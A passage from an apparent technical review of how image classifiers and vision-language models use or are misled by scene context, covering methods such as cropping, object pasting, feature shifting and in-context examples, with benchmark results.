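| 90% | 1.2 to 1 | Drill, 1.7 to 1 | Drill, 834 to 1 |

A little doubt matters most when the prior is extreme. The system that had learned odds of 5,000 to 1 in favour of a hair dryer from its training pictures labelled even a clear drill as a hair dryer. If it assumed that 1% of bathrooms were uninformative, its prior would fall to about 190 to 1, and it would correctly favour the clear drill by 5 to 1.

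Trusting the room less in every bathroom is still a compromise. If the pixels of every blurred object favour the right answer by 2 to 1 in two-thirds of cases and the wrong answer by 2 to 1 in the rest, a system that ignores the room is right 67% of the time. A system that uses the averaged prior of 2.7 to 1 always answers "hair dryer" and is right 73% of the time. A system that knew which bathrooms were under renovation could follow the pixels in those and the room in the others, and would be right 81% of the time.

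Good contextual reasoning therefore means judging how reliable the scene is under the current conditions and weighting it accordingly. A fixed rule of always or never using the scene can't reach the 81%.

### Learning how far to trust the scene

A system in a new environment usually has plenty of images but no correct labels for them. Several researchers have shown that unlabelled data can still reveal whether an unreliable cue is worth using.

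Zuo and Wang fit a separate predictor for each combination of measurements. For every training environment, they record each predictor's error and a summary of the measurements, such as how much X varies and how closely it follows C₂. They then train a rule to choose a predictor from the summary, which they can calculate in a new environment without knowing Y. In their example, noise in X makes X vary more without any change in C₂, so the rule learns to choose a predictor that doesn't use X when this pattern appears.

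The rule's average error was 2.11, lower than always using X (2.29) or never using it (3.38). But it could learn when to drop X only if some training environments had disrupted X; otherwise, it did no better than always using X. With very few and very noisy observations, it did worse than always using X because it sometimes dropped X by mistake.

The gains on real data were smaller. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather measurements, treating each day as an environment. Their method had an average error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. A method that keeps only invariant cues found none, so its predictions didn't use the weather, and its error was 47.4. In a second test, on incomes in different US states, the improvement over ordinary regression was tiny.

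On the bicycle data, the best method, with an error of 30.4, adjusted the weight of every measurement to the day. That flexibility is risky in unfamiliar conditions. In one version of the income test, a similar method had nearly twice the error of ordinary regression, mainly because Alaska was so unlike the states in its training data. Zuo and Wang's own method avoided this failure. It used one predictor for all states and could only reduce the weight of each measurement, by an amount that depended on the state.

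In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use reliable cues to learn what an unreliable cue means in a new environment. In the earlier example, a network learned that cows usually stand on grass and seals on beaches. Suppose that in a new region, cows and seals are equally common, but nine in ten cows are on beaches and nine in ten seals are on grass. Suppose also that a classifier using only the animal's appearance is right 75% of the time for cows and for seals.

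The classifier first labels the new photographs itself. On beaches, it labels three-quarters of the cows and a quarter of the seals "cow", which comes to 70% of the animals there. The next step corrects for its known error rates:

share of cows = (share labelled "cow" − share of seals mislabelled) ÷ (share of cows labelled correctly − share of seals mislabelled)

This gives (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.9, which is the true figure. The system has learned from its own imperfect labels that the odds of an animal on a beach being a cow are now 9 to 1. Using the odds rule to combine this with the animal's appearance raises the system's accuracy from 75% to 90%.

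Eastwood and colleagues prove that this works with enough unlabelled data, even if the first classifier is only slightly better than chance. Their proof requires that the reliable cue relate to the label in the same way in the new environment, that the classifier's error rates be known, and that the two cues be independent once the label is known. Torralba's simplified odds rule makes a similar independence assumption, which is often false for real photographs. Eastwood and colleagues' method still worked well in one simulation where the cues were not independent, for reasons they only partly understand.

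They also tested the method on images of digits in which colour predicted the label better than shape during training, but the relationship between colour and label was reversed in the test. Standard training scored 27.9%. Using shape alone scored 70.6%, and relearning how colour related to the label from unlabelled images raised this to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. On pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, the same step added only 2 to 3 percentage points.

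In *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), "context" means earlier unlabelled images from the same environment, not the scene around an object. The researchers trained a network to label each image using these earlier images as additional input. They prove that the network behaves like one with standard training when there are no earlier images, and that it can approach the best predictor for its current environment when there are enough of them.

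In a handwriting test that treated each writer as a separate environment, accuracy rose from 78.7% with no earlier images to 87.2% with 25 from the same writer. A model with standard training reached 79.3%. When the researchers mixed different writers' images during training, accuracy with 25 images was only 81.1%, so most of the gain came from learning to use what one writer's images have in common.

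The other results are less clear. On tumour images from different hospitals, the network scored 92.0% with no earlier images and 90.7% with 25, while standard training scored 68.6%, so the advantage didn't come from adapting to the hospital. It may partly reflect a weak baseline, because Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they tried on this collection performed about equally well after proper tuning.

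*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that a set of images helps only if a single image doesn't already reveal its environment. One photograph is enough to recognise a bathroom, but it may take several from the same building to learn that drills are common in the bathrooms there.

Unlabelled images can also make a network worse. Some older methods train a network to represent images from the old and new environments as similarly as possible. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), this often aligns the backgrounds instead of the objects. Gupta and colleagues similarly warn that a network could adapt to a harmful correlation because that correlation predicts well in the current environment.

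### Changes that unlabelled data cannot tell apart

Zuo and Wang also prove that no method can always judge reliability this way. For example, extra noise with a variance of 4 could affect either the hidden cause C₁ or the substitute X. Either way, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and its relationship with C₂ stays the same, so anyone who can see only C₂ and X can't tell the two environments apart, however much data they collect.

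| Source of the extra noise | C₂ alone | C₂ and X | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause, C₁ | 6 | 2.5 | Keep X |
| Substitute, X | 2 | 2.5 | Drop X |

When C₁ varies more, X becomes more useful, because X is the only clue to C₁. If the same variation occurs in X alone, it is noise. Any rule based only on unlabelled measurements has to make the same choice in both environments, so it must be wrong in one of them. When Zuo and Wang simulated the two cases, their method's error was between those of the two fixed predictors.

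A system that sees blurred objects in an unusual variety of rooms could face a similar problem. The rooms are valuable clues if the objects themselves have become more varied, but not if someone has shuffled ordinary objects between rooms. A few correct labels would often show which has happened, as would knowing where the images came from. Eastwood and colleagues' method can do more without labels only because it assumes that one cue is still reliable.

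### Do the usual tests break the correlation?

Methods designed to ignore unreliable cues usually haven't beaten standard training when conditions change, though we would expect them to if those cues were so harmful. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared several such methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training did at least as well.

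Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many of these tests don't change the correlations enough to make relying on them harmful. With the cows and seals, for example, a network that always follows the scene is right 90% of the time when nine in ten animals are in their usual place, while one that uses only the blurred animal is right 75% of the time. If the test puts eight in ten animals in their usual place, the correlation is weaker, but following the scene is still more accurate, by 80% to 75%. It becomes less accurate only when fewer than 75% of the animals are in their usual place. When just one in ten is, following the scene is right 10% of the time, and using only the animal is still right 75% of the time.

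Researchers can look for this problem by comparing many networks. On most popular benchmarks, networks that score higher under the training conditions also score higher under the new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that this strong pattern should not appear when a test can reliably reveal dependence on a misleading cue. They found the pattern in most of the leading benchmarks they examined, so they conclude that those benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of ignoring such cues.

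*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of a collection of satellite images, whose test images come from later years than its training images but do not reverse the link between places and labels. The test for the coloured digits does reverse the link, but even there the training data make a large difference. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that networks did very badly on the reversed digits until the researchers added a training set with a similar reversal. Zuo and Wang's method likewise requires training data in which the substitute fails.

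Misleading cues do harm in some real settings. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the network learned to use the tube as a clue. Such a network could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

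But a good benchmark doesn't always have to reverse the correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues' conditions select tests in which relying on the cue is harmful, so standard training is bound to look worse on them. If real changes mostly weaken correlations without reversing them, the popular benchmarks reflect everyday performance fairly, and using the scene is often the right choice. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), the special methods significantly outperformed standard training only when the misleading correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model that had never been exposed to the misleading cue. The choice of method therefore depends on which changes a system is likely to face, and we can't determine that from average scores on existing tests.

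Those averages can also hide reversals within a single test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched popular benchmarks for groups of images on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Some of these groups made up more than half of the test images. Because the researchers looked for such groups deliberately, their results show that the groups exist but not how often a user would meet one. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the examples include X-ray networks that improved at diagnosis overall but got worse for patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

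## Does removing, keeping or weighing context make models more robust?

Researchers have tried to stop unusual scenes from misleading networks by removing the scene, changing the training images so that the scene no longer predicts the object, or adjusting how much the network relies on the scene in each image. A method makes a network more robust only if it raises accuracy on unusual images without lowering it much on ordinary ones, where the scene usually helps.

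A smaller gap between scores on typical and atypical photographs isn't enough to show that a model is more robust. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola and colleagues trained the detector Co-DINO with Mosaic, a common technique that stitches several training photographs into one. The gap on COCO photographs fell from 9.2 to 6.4 points, but only because the detector's score dropped by 7.1 points on typical photographs and by 4.3 on atypical ones.

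### Cropping to the object

Most methods for suppressing the background mask it, replace it, or penalise the network for using it during training. This leaves the network with little other information to use when the object is hard to see. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) proposes RCOR, a method that keeps both object and background information and chooses between them.

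RCOR first runs a detector that draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without trying to name it. Each box gets an objectness score, which is lower for fragments and unclear regions. A classifier then labels each crop, and the full image, with a confidence for each label. Every crop gets a score:

crop score = objectness × confidence

RCOR picks the crop with the highest score. It then scores the full image by multiplying the confidence for that image by the highest objectness of any box in it, and keeps whichever answer scores higher. If the chosen crop has the highest objectness, both confidences have the same weight, so RCOR keeps the more confident answer.

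Janouskova and colleagues give an example of each outcome, using CLIP. CLIP labelled a crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the full image "car" with 80%. It labelled a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence, but labelled the full image "tennis ball" with 89%. RCOR produced the correct label both times.

The next table compares the full image, the crop and RCOR's choice for three networks. ConvNeXt is a small convolutional network, SigLIP2 is a vision-language model that matches images to text as CLIP does, and EVA-02 is a large vision transformer. ObjectNet shows everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong.

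| Network | Test images | Full image | Crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| | CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| | ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| | ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| | CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| | ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
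| | ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet | 90.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| | CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds | 85.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| | ObjectNet | 57.5% | 61.9% | 61.6% |
| | ImageNet-A | 67.1% | 67.3% | 69.5% |

Cropping made ConvNeXt much more accurate on unusual images and barely reduced its accuracy on ordinary ones. It was much less useful for the stronger networks. SigLIP2 lost 5 points on ImageNet and some accuracy on ObjectNet, and EVA-02 became less accurate on animals with uncommon backgrounds. A network that already handles unusual scenes well has less to gain from removing the background, and it still loses accuracy when the crop shows the wrong thing.

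The gains for ConvNeXt also overstate the effect of removing the scene, because cropping enlarges the object as well as isolating it. Classifiers normally receive only the central part of a photograph, but Janouskova and colleagues left out this step in their full-image test. With this standard central crop, which does not locate the object, ConvNeXt scored 37.5% on ObjectNet, so it could achieve nearly all of its improvement there without a detector. On ImageNet-A, it scored only 13.8% with the central crop, so finding the object mattered much more. But full-image classifiers start from a low score on ImageNet-A because the dataset was built from photographs that such classifiers got wrong.

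### Choosing between the crop and the full picture

RCOR matched or beat the full image in 11 of the table's 12 rows. But on ordinary images, ConvNeXt gained only 1.0 point and SigLIP2 only 0.3, while EVA-02 lost 0.8. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to ensembling, since two combined predictions tend to beat either one alone. Combining predictions from two slightly different views of the full image might also have improved the results, without using context any better.

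They also identify poor localisation as the method's main limit. This is clearest on Hard ImageNet, which covers 15 kinds of object that are strongly associated with their backgrounds. Cropping cut SigLIP2's accuracy there from 74.4% to 57.3%, and RCOR brought it back up to 73.1%.

A further test suggests that localisation is only part of the problem. When the researchers told the detector which object to look for, its boxes improved, but ConvNeXt's accuracy on Hard ImageNet crops fell from 76.4% to 66.3%. The less precise boxes had probably included some useful background. But better boxes raised the accuracy of a ConvNeXt trained on crops from 72.3% to 80.9%. A network trained on images with backgrounds may therefore need retraining before it can do without them, even if the detector works well.

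RCOR's other weakness is that it relies on confidence, and a network can be confident in a wrong answer. Spawrious, a collection of generated dog pictures, tests this by pairing each breed with one kind of background in the training images and a different kind in the test images. A ConvNeXt trained on the full pictures scored 37.9% on the test, while one trained on crops scored 94.3%. RCOR scored 83.0%, 11 points below the crop network, because the full-image network was often more confident in its wrong answer than the crop network was in its right one.

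The score on full images varied a lot between versions of the same network saved during training, because nearly all of them looked perfect on the validation images. A ResNet-50 scored 80.9% on full images, 96.4% on crops and 91.9% with RCOR. The best of the other training methods scored 90.2%, and invariant risk minimization, the method behind the cows and camels example, scored 75.5%. SigLIP2, which was not trained on these misleading pairs, scored 95.3% on full images.

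For fungi, removing context can discard useful information, because many species grow only in certain places and the surroundings may include other specimens of the same species. Cropping to the fungus lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy, averaged over species, from 47.6% to 45.0%, and that of BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, from 18.6% to 13.6%. Combining the crop with the full picture raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 48.2%. Some of the loss from cropping came from the detector, which had more trouble with fungi than with dogs. The researchers also had to give the full picture more weight for fungi than for other objects, and they chose that weight using labelled fungus images, which a system facing unfamiliar conditions would not have.

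Context can also come from outside the image. In another fungus test, Janouskova and colleagues used the recorded habitat to calculate how likely each species was, then adjusted the network's predictions, much as in the odds rule. This raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops and from 43.5% to 47.3% for full images. The month of the sighting added just under 2 points. Because this prior is separate from the image, someone could correct it for a new region without retraining the network.

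The researchers also tried learning the weights with a small network that combined the two predictions. This could help when the test images resembled the training images, but it did not work reliably across image collections, so they kept the fixed rule. CRTNet, from Bomatter and colleagues, learns such a weight from the object's appearance, but the same limit applies to any weight that a network learns from one set of conditions.

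### Pasting in unlikely companions

Another approach is to change the training images instead of the input at test time. If toasters appear beside giraffes as well as microwaves, nearby objects become a less useful shortcut for recognising a toaster. Gairola and colleagues do this with Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, which pastes cut-out objects into training photographs and favours the objects least likely to appear there.

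The method takes the largest labelled object in a photograph as the anchor, *a*. It then chooses each kind of object to paste, *j*, with a probability proportional to:

exp(β × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) ÷ 2

The NPMI score compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance. A is therefore 0 for objects that always appear together and 1 for objects that never do. β sets how strongly the method favors combining objects that rarely appear together. When β is 0, all kinds of object are equally likely, as in ordinary pasting. Gairola and colleagues set β to 3.5.

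In the earlier invented example, a toaster and a microwave had a score of 0.5, and a toaster and a car had a score of −0.33. Their A values are therefore 0.25 and 0.67, and their weights are about 2.4 and 10.3. A giraffe, which never appears with a toaster in COCO, has an A value of 1 and a weight of about 33. The method is therefore about 14 times as likely to paste a giraffe beside the toaster as it is to paste a microwave there.

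The method keeps the original photographs, so the network still sees typical combinations. In the last part of training, it adds a small number of unusual scenes from the image generator used for STRANGE-Bench, the synthetic test of typical and atypical companions. None of these scenes is in the test. Finally, it averages the network's weights from before and after this stage.

The next table shows the results for DINOv3, the vision transformer that lost the most accuracy when objects appeared with unusual companions. The synthetic scores are averages over scenes with zero to four companions.

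| Training method | Real, atypical score | Real, gap | Synthetic, atypical score | Synthetic, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.3 | 5.5 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Pasting real cut-outs | 75.1 | 3.7 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| Pasting real and generated cut-outs | 76.1 | 4.1 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| The same, with Anchor-Atypicality Sampling | 76.8 | 3.9 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

Compared with standard training, the full method cut the gap by 23.0 points on synthetic scenes but only 1.6 on real photographs. Ordinary performance, measured by the overall COCO score, rose from 81.9 to 82.5. The detectors showed a similar pattern. Co-DINO's gap, for example, fell from 6.3 to 1.0 on synthetic scenes but only from 9.2 to 8.8 on real ones.

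Favoring unlikely pairings contributes almost nothing to the narrowing of the gap. Pasting objects at random accounts for 22.9 of the 23.0 points on synthetic scenes and 1.4 of the 1.6 on real photographs. Across four training runs per method, the gap on real photographs averaged 4.2 points with random pasting and 4.1 with the new method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Together, favoring unlikely pairings and adding generated scenes did raise the score on atypical synthetic scenes by about a point.

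### How much comes from training on synthetic images?

The network trained with the full method had seen generated cut-outs and scenes from the same generator as the test, so it might have learned what such images look like. The results with real cut-outs count against this as the main explanation, because training on them closed 17.9 points of the 23.0-point gap without any generated images. Another method, which replaced objects with generated versions but added no new companions, left a gap of 21.8 points. The improvement therefore came mostly from seeing new combinations, though generated cut-outs may account for some of the rest.

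Gairola and colleagues tested in two other ways whether the improvement depended on the generator. The improvement was about the same on 3,234 test scenes whose kinds of object never appeared in the generated training scenes. They also tested the detectors on some scenes redrawn with a second generator. On combinations that never occur in COCO, Co-DINO scored 80.7 with standard training, 88.0 with random pasting and 89.2 with the full method. The second generator is a smaller version of the first, though, and only 136 of these scenes passed the checks.

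A more serious limit is that the improvement hardly carried over to other real photographs. On atypical photographs from Objects365, DINOv3 scored 32.2 with standard training and 32.3 with the full method. Pasting only real cut-outs did slightly better, at 33.7. Pasting seems to teach a network to handle several clearly visible objects that do not belong together, like those in STRANGE-Bench images. Real photographs also contain small, hidden and blurred objects, and training on clear cut-outs helps little with those.

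### Deleting the surroundings or varying them

Gairola and colleagues also tried removing surrounding objects instead of adding them. In photographs with exactly two kinds of object, they erased one kind and filled in the hole. DINOv3's gap on synthetic scenes shrank only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while its gap on real photographs grew from 4.8 to 5.2 and its overall COCO score fell from 80.9 to 80.1. They conclude that a network learns to ignore context from images in which the context varies, not from images in which it is removed. An image of an object alone still differs from an image of that object among unusual ones.

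The comparison favours pasting, because the deletion test changed at most about a third of the photographs and removed one kind of object from each, whereas pasting could add up to 20 objects to one photograph. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) offers a more even comparison. Its method divides each image into seven regions, which a vision-language model ranks by how much they reveal about the correct label. During training, the method keeps the top region and swaps the other six for regions of the same rank from another image, without changing the label. For example, a bird might keep its body but get the water, trees and sky of a random photograph.

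Feng and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and surroundings, or for each type of surroundings, in four image collections. Averaged over the collections, accuracy in the worst group was 47.8% with standard training, 55.5% when the network received the regions in ranked order, and 65.3% when the method also swapped them. Discarding the low-ranked regions gave 62.4%. Varying the surroundings beat deleting them by only about 3 points on average, and on one collection deletion did slightly better in the worst group.

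The averages give rare and common combinations equal weight, so they do not show how much accuracy the method would lose on an ordinary mix of images. One of the collections also consists of faces, where the misleading cue is not a scene. Most of the gain depends on how the regions are ranked. Ranking them at random or by size gave much worse results, because the method then often swapped out the object itself.

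### Adjusting context inside a network

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers try to adjust for context when the network is already in use. *PerceptionCLIP* describes a method in which CLIP first infers attributes such as the background and the object's orientation, then uses them to classify the object. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, instead change the list of numbers, *h*, that summarises an image partway through a network. Their method, CONTXT, averages these lists over several pictures of a familiar setting, such as farms, and over several pictures of the new setting, such as beaches. It then moves the image's summary towards the first average and away from the second:

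new h = h + α × (farm average − h) − β × (beach average − h)

Here α and β are the strengths of the two adjustments (this β is unrelated to the one used for pasting). When they are equal, the two *h* terms in brackets cancel:

new h = h + α × (farm average − beach average)

CONTXT then applies the same shift to every picture from the beach, whatever the picture shows, so it adapts to the place but not to how reliable the scene is in each picture.

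The demonstration uses one photograph of a cow on a beach and VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014. The network first labelled the cow a French bulldog. Adding the farm average changed the label to "ox", but only within a narrow range of strengths, and adding too much produced "barn". Also subtracting the beach average increased the network's confidence in the right answer and made the result less sensitive to the exact strength. Adding an average of city pictures never worked. The network's summary therefore held enough information to recognise the cow after a simple adjustment, but the demonstration does not show how the same shift would affect recognition of a seal, which the beach helps the network recognise.

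The benchmark evidence is broader but less specific to scenes. Delanois and colleagues trained one classifier on photographs and tested it on art, cartoons and sketches. They trained another on pictures from one wildlife camera and tested it on pictures from other cameras. Removing the new setting and adding the familiar one raised average accuracy in the new conditions by 8 to 10%, with gains of 20% on cartoons and 25% at one camera. Accuracy in the original conditions did not change. Removing the new setting alone gave small gains, while adding the familiar setting alone had little effect or lowered accuracy.

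These figures use the strengths that scored best in a sweep of test results, so a user who had to choose the strengths in advance might gain less. The user must also know which setting each picture comes from and have sample pictures of that setting. Cartoons differ from photographs in style more than in context, and a new wildlife camera changes more than the background. The benchmarks therefore show that shifting a network's internal summary can help it adapt to new conditions, but they don't show that scene context was the problem.

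### Giving a vision-language model examples

Users can't easily retrain a large vision-language model or edit its internal states, but they can change the prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 32 worked examples before the real question. Each example had an image, a question and the right answer. The tasks included counting an animal's legs, naming the colour of an animal or the shape of a road sign, and describing where one object was relative to another. Some images were ordinary, and others contradicted expectations, such as a peacock with three legs.

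With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on the altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A smaller, 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models the answer format, scores should have risen equally on both kinds of image. The models could evidently detect the unusual details but had given the answers expected for ordinary images. The largest model gained less, 12.3 points, on the task closest to scene context, describing where objects are.

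In leg counting, the largest model's 29.4-point gain on altered animals came with a 6.3-point loss on ordinary ones. The examples also contained roughly equal numbers of ordinary and altered images. Altered images were common in the test but would not be for most users, so 16 such examples could make a model with an accurate prior rely on that prior too little.

Unlike Li and colleagues' training on 600 questions, which changed the model itself, examples in a prompt last only as long as the conversation.

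### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This might lead a model to check the image again or to rely more on its own text and general knowledge. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports both possibilities.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence for a benefit. Its 554 image pairs each contain an ordinary picture and a copy in which an object has the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number of parts, so most of these errors were not random miscounts.

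The researchers turned on reasoning in four models, two versions each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points with multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number. These gains are small next to the 48-point gap between models and people. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal contributed to the models' errors.

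Other studies found that reasoning made models worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that reasoning models were less accurate and hallucinated more on general visual tests than similar models without reasoning, and paid less attention to the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that adding a reasoning step shifted attention from the image to text. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which attention to the image declined as the reasoning grew longer, and identifies "divergent thinking" as another cause of hallucination.

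A fall in attention to the image may not mean that the model uses the image less. Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a long chain of text can reduce the image's share even if the model has already taken what it needs from it. A rise in errors is better evidence, but training a model to reason can also change its abilities in other ways that might cause errors.

There is little direct evidence about scene context. *CounterCount* tests knowledge about objects, and the studies of hallucination mostly use general tests. The closest results come from Li and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning did not help Qwen3-VL-8B. Both results are for one small model from 2025, so the strongest current models may behave differently. A clear test would show models the same object in scenes where it belongs and scenes where it doesn't, with reasoning on and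 off and answer length held constant.

### Where stronger expectations do harm

Strong expectations are most dangerous when a system is meant to find unusual cases. In one documented case, a network relied on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, so it could miss patients who had not been treated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 100 to 1 against a collapsed lung before anyone looks at the X-ray, and that the lung's appearance favours a collapse by 10 to 1. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 against. If missing a collapse is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a doctor, the system should still request the check. But if the network also treats the absence of the tube as evidence of 20 to 1 against a collapse, the odds become 200 to 1 against, and the system doesn't request the check.

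If the system flagged patients for checks more readily, it would catch this patient, but it would also flag many more healthy ones, because most of them have no tube either. The tube is context in the sense that it isn't the collapsed lung, but cropping would not remove it, because it lies within the part of the picture that shows the lungs. Training on X-rays of untreated patients would address the cause more directly, because the training data would then include collapsed lungs without tubes.

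Removing context can also cause errors. In the fungus photographs, the surroundings carried information about the species, and cropping them out made both networks less accurate. One of Janouskova and colleagues' examples, a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, gives reasons both to remove context and to keep it. The snow suggests a snow leopard, but a record of the location would suggest a cheetah.
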